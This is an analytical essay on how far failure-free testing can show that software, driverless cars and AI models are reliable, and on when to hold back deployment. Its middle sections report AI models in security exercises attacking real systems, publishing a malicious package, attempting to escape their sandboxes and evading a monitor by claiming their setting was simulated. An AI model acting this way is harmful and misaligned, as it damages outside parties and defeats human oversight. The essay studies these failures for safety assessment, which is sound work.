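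Another approach is to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Each repair makes the next bug harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

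Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer should expect after a clean test. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees t0 hours without a failure, then

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t0 / (t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 91% chance of running another 100 hours without one, a 50% chance of another 1,000, and a 9% chance of another 10,000. For the chance of another billion hours to reach 50%, the system must first run for a billion without failing. Engineers might build a system that reliable, but they would not know it until people had used it for a very long time.

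Faster testing helps in some cases because the bound depends on the number of uses, not the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day could reach their target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, gain nothing from tests at that speed. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made huge simulated tests feasible, but that the test equipment then becomes a source of doubt. A billion clean tests cannot remove a one-in-1,000 chance that the simulator is unfaithful or that the program checking the answers marks them wrongly.

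Aviation authorities responded by certifying software on the quality of its engineering and documentation, without asking for a demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this sets a very demanding requirement and then accepts evidence that cannot show the software meets it. Others concluded from the same arguments that regulators are right not to ask for a failure rate nobody can demonstrate.

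### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied the bound to self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car does at least as well would take 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate itself to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles could be enough for those.

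Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers in several American cities, has now covered nearly that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas.

The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is strong for injuries. The cars had about 180 crashes in which anyone was hurt, 82% fewer than the 1,020 or so that human drivers would have had. They had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, instead of 58, a reduction of 95%. With so few serious crashes, the fleet may have been lucky, but even if the expected number were nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

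Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, one would expect about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with none would fall just short of 95% confidence. With one death, the distance required would rise to about 435 million miles. A proper comparison would also need the death rate for the streets where Waymo drives, which differs from the national one.

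A record with no failures is stronger evidence of safety when more failures were expected. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in either Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding them all. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and a fleet no safer than that would avoid both about 15% of the time.

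Waymo has an interest in these figures, but others have reached similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. It also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, though in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than for the general driving population.

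No such conclusion is possible for other companies' robotaxis. IIHS notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. This comparison covers every company but cannot show how often any company's vehicles crash.

Testing can show that a system is bad much faster than it can show that one is good. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a freely available driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A car with that crash rate has about a one in twenty chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash.

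Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not show that self-driving cars were safe before the public used them. Waymo's record supports this conclusion, because the company gathered most of its evidence while carrying paying passengers. It could do so because most crashes are minor and no single crash ends the programme. A system whose first serious failure would be a catastrophe cannot build up its record this way.

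### What changes when the system is an AI model

The bound holds only if future uses resemble past ones, the system stays the same, people notice its failures, and one failure doesn't make others more likely. If the record comes from tests, the system must also behave in use as it did in the tests. Some of these assumptions are doubtful for Waymo's data, and all of them are doubtful for AI models that act as agents. A series of incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 shows why.

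Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic gives them security exercises in which they try to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find hidden information. According to the instructions for exercises built by an outside partner, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In seven runs, models attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

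Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack and the safeguards removed for these tests are in place. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

#### Do future uses resemble past ones?

Software's failure rate depends on the environment in which it runs. Littlewood and Strigini write that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert one rate into the other. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and includes almost no driving in snow, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts say the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's record is therefore poor evidence of how its cars would perform on a freeway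 in a blizzard.

People give AI agents a wider variety of tasks, and the tasks often get harder as trust grows. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 tasks without a failure, but only ten of them touched live customer records. For tasks that touch those records, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, because it rests on only ten uses.

An average failure rate can be misleadingly low when the situation that triggers failures is rare, as Anthropic's incidents show. After finding them, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 70 million. But when researchers built a replica of the situation Mythos 5 had faced, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

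#### Does the system stay the same?

Waymo pools miles driven with many versions of its software, because splitting them by version would leave too few for a comparison. Recent versions account for most of the miles, and the pooled figure is a fair measure of how much harm the fleet has prevented, but it is weaker evidence about next month's version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a faulty repair can make software worse by any amount, and that the only way to find out from its performance is to run it again for a long time.

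AI developers replace whole models within months, so each model has a limited time to build a record. A company that gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day for three months gets about 90,000 uses, enough at best to show a failure rate below one in 30,000. A developer whose model handles a million tasks a day could show a rate 1,000 times lower, if it could tell which tasks had failed.

A new model can be better or worse than the one before. In one of Anthropic's tests, models doing coding work could try to escape their closed environment. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to in 35% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. A user who judged each Mythos model by its predecessor would have trusted Mythos 5 too much and Mythos 5.1 too little.

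Small differences are also hard to see in advance. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that staff found more useful. That version scored slightly worse on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the training that the other version received.

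#### Do people notice the failures?

If people notice only a fraction d of a system's failures, the upper bound on its failure rate after n uses with no noticed failures rises from 3/n to 3/(n·d). For example, if people miss nine failures in ten, the bound after 1,000 such uses is 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 1,000.

One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not discover it until August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts, but an AI agent had helped to select them and had missed some. One of the company's AI monitors would probably have overlooked the Mythos 5 incident too. The monitor flagged only about 1% of that model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers showed the monitor only the model's actions and their results, without its reasoning,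 it flagged about half.

Teams of agents do not reliably report their own mistakes either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response fully removed the error. An AI model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, someone who counts every run without an alarm as a success would count many failures as successes.

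#### Are the failures independent?

Two copies of a model have the same flaws. If 1,000 clean uses consist of 20 situations, each repeated 50 times with almost no variation, they may provide little more evidence than 20 separate uses, for which the bound on the failure rate is 14%. Failures can also occur together. In four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents, the same model attempted the same exercise and attacked the same company.

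Shared flaws also weaken the case for having one system check another. Butler and Finelli give an example in which three teams separately write versions of the same program and the computer uses the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. That calculation doesn't hold if the failures aren't independent. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, which Littlewood and Strigini describe, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

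Voting can still make a system more reliable, but it is hard to show by how much, because the joint failures that matter may be too rare to appear in any feasible test. An AI monitor that reads another model's reasoning can also fail by adopting that model's error. In the Mythos 5 case, the error that led the model to attack a real system also led the monitor to treat the attack as harmless.

#### Does behaviour in tests match behaviour in use?

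A conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input whether or not anyone is testing it, so testers mainly have to choose realistic inputs. An AI model may look for signs of whether its situation is real and act differently depending on what it finds. A thousand clean tests would then show how the model behaves when the signs point to a test.

In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation and treated this as a reason to carry on. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which Anthropic also lists as a risk, that a model will behave better in tests than in use. Anthropic calls the model's reasoning biased, because separate copies shown the same evidence without the history were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Clearer evidence did not change Mythos 5's behaviour much, and it stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous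 proof that the system was real.

Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, but it has since added one. In the replica, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, much less often than Mythos 5. Each time, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the result does not show what they would do in a real system.

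A more convincing replica might settle this, but building one becomes harder as models get better at spotting imitations. Adding a test for each failure that comes to light only deals with failures that have already occurred, and the remaining ones are those that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic says that predicting a model's behaviour in use from tests is an open research problem.

### Other grounds for confidence

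A record of success is only one kind of evidence. If other kinds can justify strong confidence before testing starts, a modest record is enough to support a strong claim. For example, anyone who knows how a light switch works can be confident, without a billion clean trials, that it will not launch a missile, because they can see that the two are not connected.

Conservative Bayesian methods make this precise. Bayesian methods combine what someone believed beforehand with what they then observed, and the conservative versions assume the worst about anything the person cannot justify. Suppose an assessor can defend a probability θ that a program has no fault of the relevant kind, and claims nothing else. If it does have a fault, it fails with some unknown probability p on each use. After n clean uses,

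chance of failure on the next use = (1 − θ)·p·(1 − p)^n / (θ + (1 − θ)·(1 − p)^n)

The assessor then takes the value of p that gives the worst answer. A large p would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a tiny p hardly matters, so the worst value lies in between. The results after 1,000 uses without a failure are as follows.

| Defensible confidence beforehand that there is no fault | Worst-case chance of failure on the next use |
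|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 380 |
| 50% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 90% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 270,000 |

An assessor can use the same record to support claims that differ by a factor of 700, depending on what they can justify beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that careful engineering is best understood as evidence for a system's "probability of perfection", the probability that it has no faults that could make it fail, because removing and ruling out bugs does not show that the remaining failure rate has any particular value.

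The assessor still has to justify their initial confidence. Experience with similar products helps, but it builds confidence slowly. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 92%, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. For AI models, even that estimate may be too high, since Mythos 5 came from a developer with a long series of earlier models and still behaved unusually badly.

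Inspection works best when a design is simple. Engineers can read every line of a short program and work out what it does in each case. A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read them that way. Researchers can examine some of what happens inside a model, but the findings are often tentative. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity "weakly suggested" that the model was sometimes less sure than it claimed. A search of the model's training found no single cause for its biased reasoning.

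Mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no test can. However, a proof applies to a formal description of a system, and that description may omit something important about the world. Engineers can prove that a permission program never lets a certain account delete a file, but to prove that an agent never harms an outsider, they would first need a formal definition of harm and a usable description of everything the agent might encounter. Proof is more useful for checking certain outputs. If an agent writes a mathematical proof and a reliable program verifies each step, the agent's past record hardly matters.

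The best available evidence about current AI therefore tends to concern the simpler systems around the model. Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting the functions that safety depends on into separate, simple components. They reported that British nuclear guidelines never allowed a claim that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to use separate safety mechanisms. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. Engineers can directly check whether a machine can reach the internet, which is far easier than predicting what a model would do there, but they have to repeat the check whenever the configuration changes.

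## When it is rational to hold back

Disconnecting the computer that runs an AI model from the internet stops the model from harming anyone outside that computer, but also stops it from doing anything useful there. Likewise, a hospital that keeps a diagnostic AI away from its patients avoids the AI's mistakes but loses its correct diagnoses. In the 1970s, economists worked out when it makes sense to delay such a choice. They were thinking of forests and wild land, which people can destroy in months and may never be able to restore.

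### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about how much a project will damage the environment lowers the project's net benefits in some important cases. This generally calls for some restriction. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind taking risks.

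Averages mislead planners because they leave out what people can learn later. Planners who spare a forest can still build a road through it in ten years, when they may know more about what the forest is worth, but that knowledge is no use to them if they have already built the road. Option value is what someone gains by postponing an irreversible choice until they know more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that using averages may seem irrational, but notes that "generations of benefit/cost analysts", Fisher included, have done it.

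Suppose a company can connect an AI system to its operations now or one period later, and the system will be useful for two periods in all. With probability 0.9 the system is sound and yields 10 per period. Otherwise it yields nothing and causes an irreversible loss of 100 soon after the company connects it. Connecting now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 18 − 10 = 8

If the company waits one period and learns whether the system is sound, it can connect a sound system and reject an unsound one. It gets one period of benefit and never suffers the loss:

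0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

If the company waits and learns nothing, it faces the same risk with only one period of benefit left. Connecting would then be worth 9 − 10 = −1, so the company would do better to refuse, which makes waiting worth 0.

| Choice | Loss of 50 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect now | 13 | 8 | −82 |
| Wait and learn whether the system is sound | 9 | 9 | 9 |
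| Wait and learn nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |

By waiting, the company gives up 9, the average benefit of the first period. It also avoids, on average, a tenth of the loss from an unsound system, because one system in ten is unsound. Waiting to learn is therefore better than connecting now only if that loss is more than 90.

Option value is the difference between the last two rows of the table. Fisher's general formula for it can be written as

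option value = E[max(connect, refuse)] − max(E[connect], E[refuse])

where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term takes the better choice in each possible case and then averages the results. The second term averages first and then makes one choice for all cases. Option value can't be negative, because a company that learns something can always ignore it.

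Waiting can be the wrong choice even when the option value is positive. With a loss of 50, the option value is 9 − 4 = 5, yet the company should connect now, because connecting is worth 13 and waiting is worth 9. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* to clear up this confusion, and quoted Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says a business should go ahead with an investment only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information. With a loss of 50, deferring costs 13 − 4 = 9 and the information is worth 5, so the company should connect now. With a loss of 100, deferring costs 8 and the information is worth 9, so it should wait.

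The example assumes that the investigation finds out everything in one period. If the system would be used for many periods and the investigation took two of them, waiting would give up 18, and the loss would have to exceed 180 for waiting to be better. With a loss of 100, waiting is better only if the company's tests catch more than 90% of unsound systems, which is hard to achieve when models may act differently if they think a situation is simulated.

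Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that an action may become more beneficial later. If the developer's next version were 99% likely to be sound, waiting for it would be worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, slightly more than connecting the present version now. Developers replace AI models within months, so this may be a common reason to wait, but it depends on the next version really being safer.

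### What makes holding back worthwhile

Waiting has option value only if the failure rate is poorly known and somebody can find out more. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If engineers already know that a system fails once in 1,000 uses, waiting another year will not change that figure, and the simple delegation threshold is enough to make the decision. Fisher and Hanemann note that someone usually has to spend money or do research to get new information. A company that postpones a connection for a year without testing anything gives up a year of the system's benefits without learning more about how often it fails.

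The loss also has to be large compared with the benefit, and hard to repair. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in some sense, since nobody can get back a wasted afternoon. In practice, how reversible a loss is depends on how much time and money it would take to repair. Arrow and Fisher's developers could not undo the project, whereas a company can usually disconnect an AI system. But disconnecting it will not recover leaked medical records or revive a patient who has died.

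The connection can also become permanent if staff forget how to work without the system, which may be impossible to predict. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, showed that even a chance of getting locked in should affect the size of the first step. The step should be smaller if the risk is getting stuck with too much, and larger if the risk is getting stuck with too little.

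The case for waiting is weaker when people can intervene in time. If staff could stop 20% of failures before any harm was done, the expected loss in the example would fall from 10 to 8, and connecting now would be better than waiting. If the possible loss were 1,000, staff would have to stop more than 91% of failures for connecting now to be better. Few overseers could be relied on to do that, given that only 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command. Staff can't stop any failure that is over before a person could read a warning.

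A flaw shared by many copies of a system makes the worst outcome much worse without changing the average number of failures. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each connect a copy, and each copy has a 10% chance of failing. If the copies fail independently, about 100 hospitals will be in trouble, and the other 900 can take in their patients. If all the copies share one flaw, there is a 90% chance that none fail and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still 100, but if every hospital is in trouble, there is nowhere to send the patients. If the copies fail at the same moment, nobody can learn from the first failure in time to prevent the rest.

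Averages are a poor guide to losses like this. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes separate rules for irreversible and catastrophic harms. When regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. The second rule can justify refusing a system even when connecting it looks slightly better on average, just as a family may sensibly pay more for home insurance than its expected loss.

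### What waiting costs

The strongest argument for connecting sooner is that people suffer while others wait. In the example, the company forgoes a benefit of 9 while it waits. In medicine, waiting may mean that nobody finds a tumour in time, and that loss is as irreversible as anything the AI might cause.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in an earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The AI or physician started with two or three sentences about a patient and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second AI model held the case file and revealed only what the diagnostician asked for,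 making up a plausible result when the file had none. A third model graded the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors who debate each case. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another looks for evidence against the most likely one, and a third objects to expensive tests.

Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases in a benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references and in 22% when they could not. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

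If these emergency results held for real patients, the system would correctly diagnose 330 more people in every 1,000 than physicians would. If, say, one wrong diagnosis in 50 led to death or lasting harm, keeping the system out of use would mean that six or seven more people in every 1,000 were harmed in this way. They would be hard to identify, because doctors' mistakes like these happen in hospitals every week, whereas a patient harmed by the AI would probably make the news. A hospital board that considers only the patients the AI might harm will wait too long to adopt it.

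The calculation should include these benefits. If they raised the company's gain from 10 to 20 per period, the loss would have to exceed 180, instead of 90, before waiting was better. The gain is also larger where the alternative is worse. Nori and colleagues mention clinicians in remote and poorly equipped places. For a patient who cannot see a doctor, the alternative may be no diagnosis. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, add that demand for care is growing and its costs are rising unsustainably.

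The precautionary principle does not settle such a case. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) trace its presence in international treaties to the mid-1980s. In its best-known form, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay protecting people from serious or irreversible damage. Here, either connecting the system or leaving it disconnected could cause such damage, so the principle supports both choices.

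Competition makes waiting less attractive. If a rival would take customers worth 2 from the company in the example during the wait, waiting to learn would be worth 7, and connecting at once would be better. However, a company that waits can learn from what happens to its rival without taking the risk itself. The decision also depends on who would bear the loss. If an unsound system would mainly harm outsiders, a company has too little reason to wait, and so does its rival. Neither company would lose customers to the other if a regulator made both wait, and the regulator could come to a different decision from either company.

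Caution may also be just a preference for the status quo. One way to check is to reverse the choice, similar to the reversal test that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. Suppose the hospital had used the AI for years, and somebody proposed replacing it with physicians who were right 47% of the time, when the AI was right 80% of the time. If the board would reject that proposal as reckless, it needs to explain why it also rejects the AI. It may have a good explanation, because years of use would have given it a record of patient outcomes that it doesn't have for the AI today. For a fair comparison, the board should imagine that the AI and the physicians have equally long records.

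### From simulated cases to patients

Microsoft's study leaves open several questions about using such a system to care for patients. The most basic is how often it would diagnose a disease the patient doesn't have. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this, because none of the patients in the complex cases were healthy or had a harmless condition.

False alarms matter most when serious disease is rare. Suppose one patient in 100 has a serious disease and the system detects 83% of cases. The table shows what would happen among 10,000 patients, depending on how often the system flags someone who doesn't have the disease.

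| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | Diseases found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 | 99 | 46% |
| 5% | 83 | 495 | 14% |

In the second row, six out of seven alarms would send someone without the disease for further tests, some of them risky. A hospital can't use the complex cases to choose between these rows.

The headline figures also come from a narrow comparison with physicians. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists worked alone, without reference works or colleagues, on cases that many of them would have sent to a specialist. The later study let physicians use references, and this alone raised their score on the complex cases from 22% to 36%, but it still did not include specialist teams. Generalists are a fair comparison for a rural clinic with one doctor, but a large hospital should want to know whether the AI does better than its specialists.

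Simulated patients are also easier to question than real ones, who forget, misunderstand or leave out what embarrasses them. And a correct diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it in time. Another study in *Science* in 2026 found that an OpenAI model outperformed physicians, but Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the task had been to give a second opinion, without making decisions in real time or managing patients. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers research in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the diseases a doctor should consider along the way. MAI-DxO's debating doctors may reduce that weakness, since one of them keeps such a list.

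None of these gaps shows that the system would do badly. It beat physicians by 33 points on the emergency cases, and it could lose much of that lead in real use and still be better. The study is good evidence for offering the system to doctors as a second opinion, but much weaker evidence for letting it order treatment by itself, because nobody has measured its false alarms or its effect on patients. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians of the study with the OpenAI model, also recommends using such models as aids until researchers have tested them on patients as they come in.

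Microsoft plans a study of that sort with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This would give the hospital the information that makes waiting worthwhile, while patients still see their doctors. But EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has given no start date, and each month before the study begins further delays any benefit from using the system without producing that information.

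### Reasoned hesitancy and aversion

A person who refuses an AI system for good reasons can look just like one who dislikes machines. Asking what each would do in other circumstances helps tell them apart.

A reasoned sceptic holds people and automated systems to the same standard. Someone who rejects the diagnostic system because it is wrong in 20% of emergency cases should be at least as worried about physicians who are wrong in 53%. Someone who objects that nobody can explain the AI's conclusions should remember that doctors can't always explain theirs. A sceptic who applies equal standards can still fairly count it against a model that all its copies may miss the same disease, since different doctors make different mistakes. Equal standards also require enthusiasts to compare the AI with doctors who have their textbooks and colleagues.

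Those who hold back should also be able to say what evidence would change their decision. A hospital board might agree to connect the system if, among 2,000 ordinary patients, it missed fewer serious diseases than physicians did and wrongly flagged less than 3% of healthy people. If no result could persuade a board member, option value cannot justify the delay, because more information would not change that member's decision. The member may have another reason, such as a belief that a person should always deliver a diagnosis of cancer, and should defend that reason instead of asking for more studies. Enthusiasts should likewise be able to say what would make them disconnect the system.

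People seem able to hesitate for the right reason. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversebility effect*, a laboratory study from 1996, participants who expected to receive more information took less irreversible positions, as Henry's theory predicts. Someone who was simply attached to the status quo would have had no reason to act differently depending on whether they expected more information.

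Finally, people should be more cautious when a failure would do more harm. Suppose each use of a system gains 1 and each failure loses L. Using the system is then worthwhile only if it fails less than once in L uses. By the failure-free bound, it takes about 3L uses without a failure to show this, which is 300 uses if a failure loses 100 and three million if it loses a million. Someone who demands equally long trials for an AI that books appointments and one that sets drug doses is probably reacting to the fact that it is a machine rather than to the risk. The opposite mistake is to trust an AI to set drug doses because it books appointments well.

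A sceptic can pass all these tests by demanding evidence that nobody could collect. Sometimes that demand is correct because the stakes are too high for any feasible trial, and nuclear command is the obvious candidate. In such cases, refusing outright is more honest than saying "not yet", because waiting will not produce the evidence.

### Between refusal and full control

Arrow and Fisher considered only full development or none, but most organisations can also connect an AI system partly. When a project can be any size, the prospect of learning more does not always call for a smaller first step, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it does so in more cases than economists had recognised. A partial connection also lets an organisation learn some things that it can learn only by using the system.

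Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They thought this was less common than being able to learn without starting the project, as when biologists investigate a plant's medicinal properties. If learning depends on going ahead, the argument for waiting weakens. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the argument can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings information, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

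The most cautious way to start is for the AI to suggest a diagnosis and a doctor to decide. Doctors who see the suggestion first may adopt it, as the experts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial adopted the agent's preferred methods. Their agreement would then reveal little about the doctors or the AI. If doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the hospital can compare the two and follow up the cases in which they differed. It can then learn how often the AI is right about real patients and whether doctors can recognise its mistakes, but not what the AI would do without a doctor to stop it.

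The hospital could next let the AI take actions that people can undo. The AI might be allowed to book a scan, which a doctor can cancel, but not to prescribe a drug. This would show whether it acts sensibly over many steps, including when a test is delayed or a result goes missing. Actions that can each be undone can still do harm together, since 1,000 unnecessary scans would take up scanner time that other patients need.

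An AI limited to one ward or one disease can do the real work where a failure would affect few people. To see how much this can be worth, suppose each of the 1,000 hospitals with the shared flaw has the same gains and losses as the company in the first example, and nobody can learn anything without connecting the system.

| Policy | Total value |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 hospitals refuse | 0 |
| All connect now | 8,000 |
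| One connects now and the others follow if it goes well | 8 + 999 × 9 = 8,999 |

The single pilot is worth almost as much as free information, and it reduces the worst possible loss from 100,000 to 100. This works because the copies share the same flaws, so one hospital's experience applies to all of them. If each copy's soundness depended on local conditions, a pilot in Boston would be weak evidence about a clinic in rural Kenya.

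Any harm from a pilot also has to stay within it. Claude models attacked real systems in security exercises that were meant to be self-contained. And the pilot must last long enough for the flaw to appear. A flaw that causes harm in one case in 10,000 will probably not show up in a ward that treats 500 patients a year.

An organisation can then widen the AI's authority in steps, using the failure-free bound as a guide to their size. After n cases without a serious failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 in n, so the next n cases should bring no more than about three failures on average. A hospital that could tolerate that average can double the record at each step. If it could tolerate an average of only 0.3, each step should be a tenth as long as the record so far, and going from 1,000 cases to more than 2,000 would take eight steps. This applies only while the cases and the AI stay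 the same. Moving from scans to drug doses starts a new record, and a new version of the model largely does too.

The hospital needs to be ready to withdraw authority from the AI as well as grant it. If it decides before each step what result would make it withdraw some authority, it will find it harder to explain away bad results afterwards. It also won't be able to withdraw authority if its doctors have stopped making diagnoses themselves. To keep them in practice, the hospital could have them diagnose one patient in 50 without the AI, but at the accuracy rates in Microsoft's emergency cases, this would mean six or seven fewer correct diagnoses in every 1,000 patients. If the doctors instead wrote down their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's, they would get the same practice and those patients would still benefit from the AI's answer.

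## Nuclear command and autonomous weapons

No country has ever come under nuclear missile attack, so no warning system has a record of recognising one. A hospital can widen an AI's authority step by step because patients keep arriving and doctors soon learn whether a diagnosis was right. The people who run nuclear weapons have no such regular supply of cases for their most important decisions.

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network that connects leaders to sensors and weapons. It includes satellites, radars, command posts, radio links, launch codes and the people who work with them. The American network has more than 200 programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists. Herbert Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear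 Weapons* (2025) that AI could in principle be used wherever there is a computer, from auto-complete in a word processor to the order to launch. The case for using AI differs from one use to another.

| Use of AI | How people learn whether it was right | Time to check it | Possible result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance (predicting which parts will fail) | They inspect the parts | Days or weeks | A missile or aircraft is out of service |
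| Message routing | They send test messages | Seconds or minutes | An order or warning arrives late |
| Warning | False alarms soon come to light, but no real attack has tested the system | Minutes | A launch in response to a false alarm |
| Advice | Seldom, since experts disagree about the right answer | Months for a war plan, minutes in an attack | A leader picks a disastrous option |
| Launch authority | Only after the weapons have exploded | None | Nuclear war |

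Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. Predictive maintenance meets all of them, and launch authority meets none. The conditions are that the stakes are low, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, they can compare it with a clear ground truth, the rest of the system works without the AI, and something independent can limit the damage if the AI fails.

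The workshop's participants also considered automation safe for maintenance but risky for advice. They put early warning among the lower-stakes uses, because the United States already has older, rule-based software that merges data from several command centres. That ranking may be fair for merging data, but judging whether the data show an attack is much harder, as a Soviet officer found in 1983.

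### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

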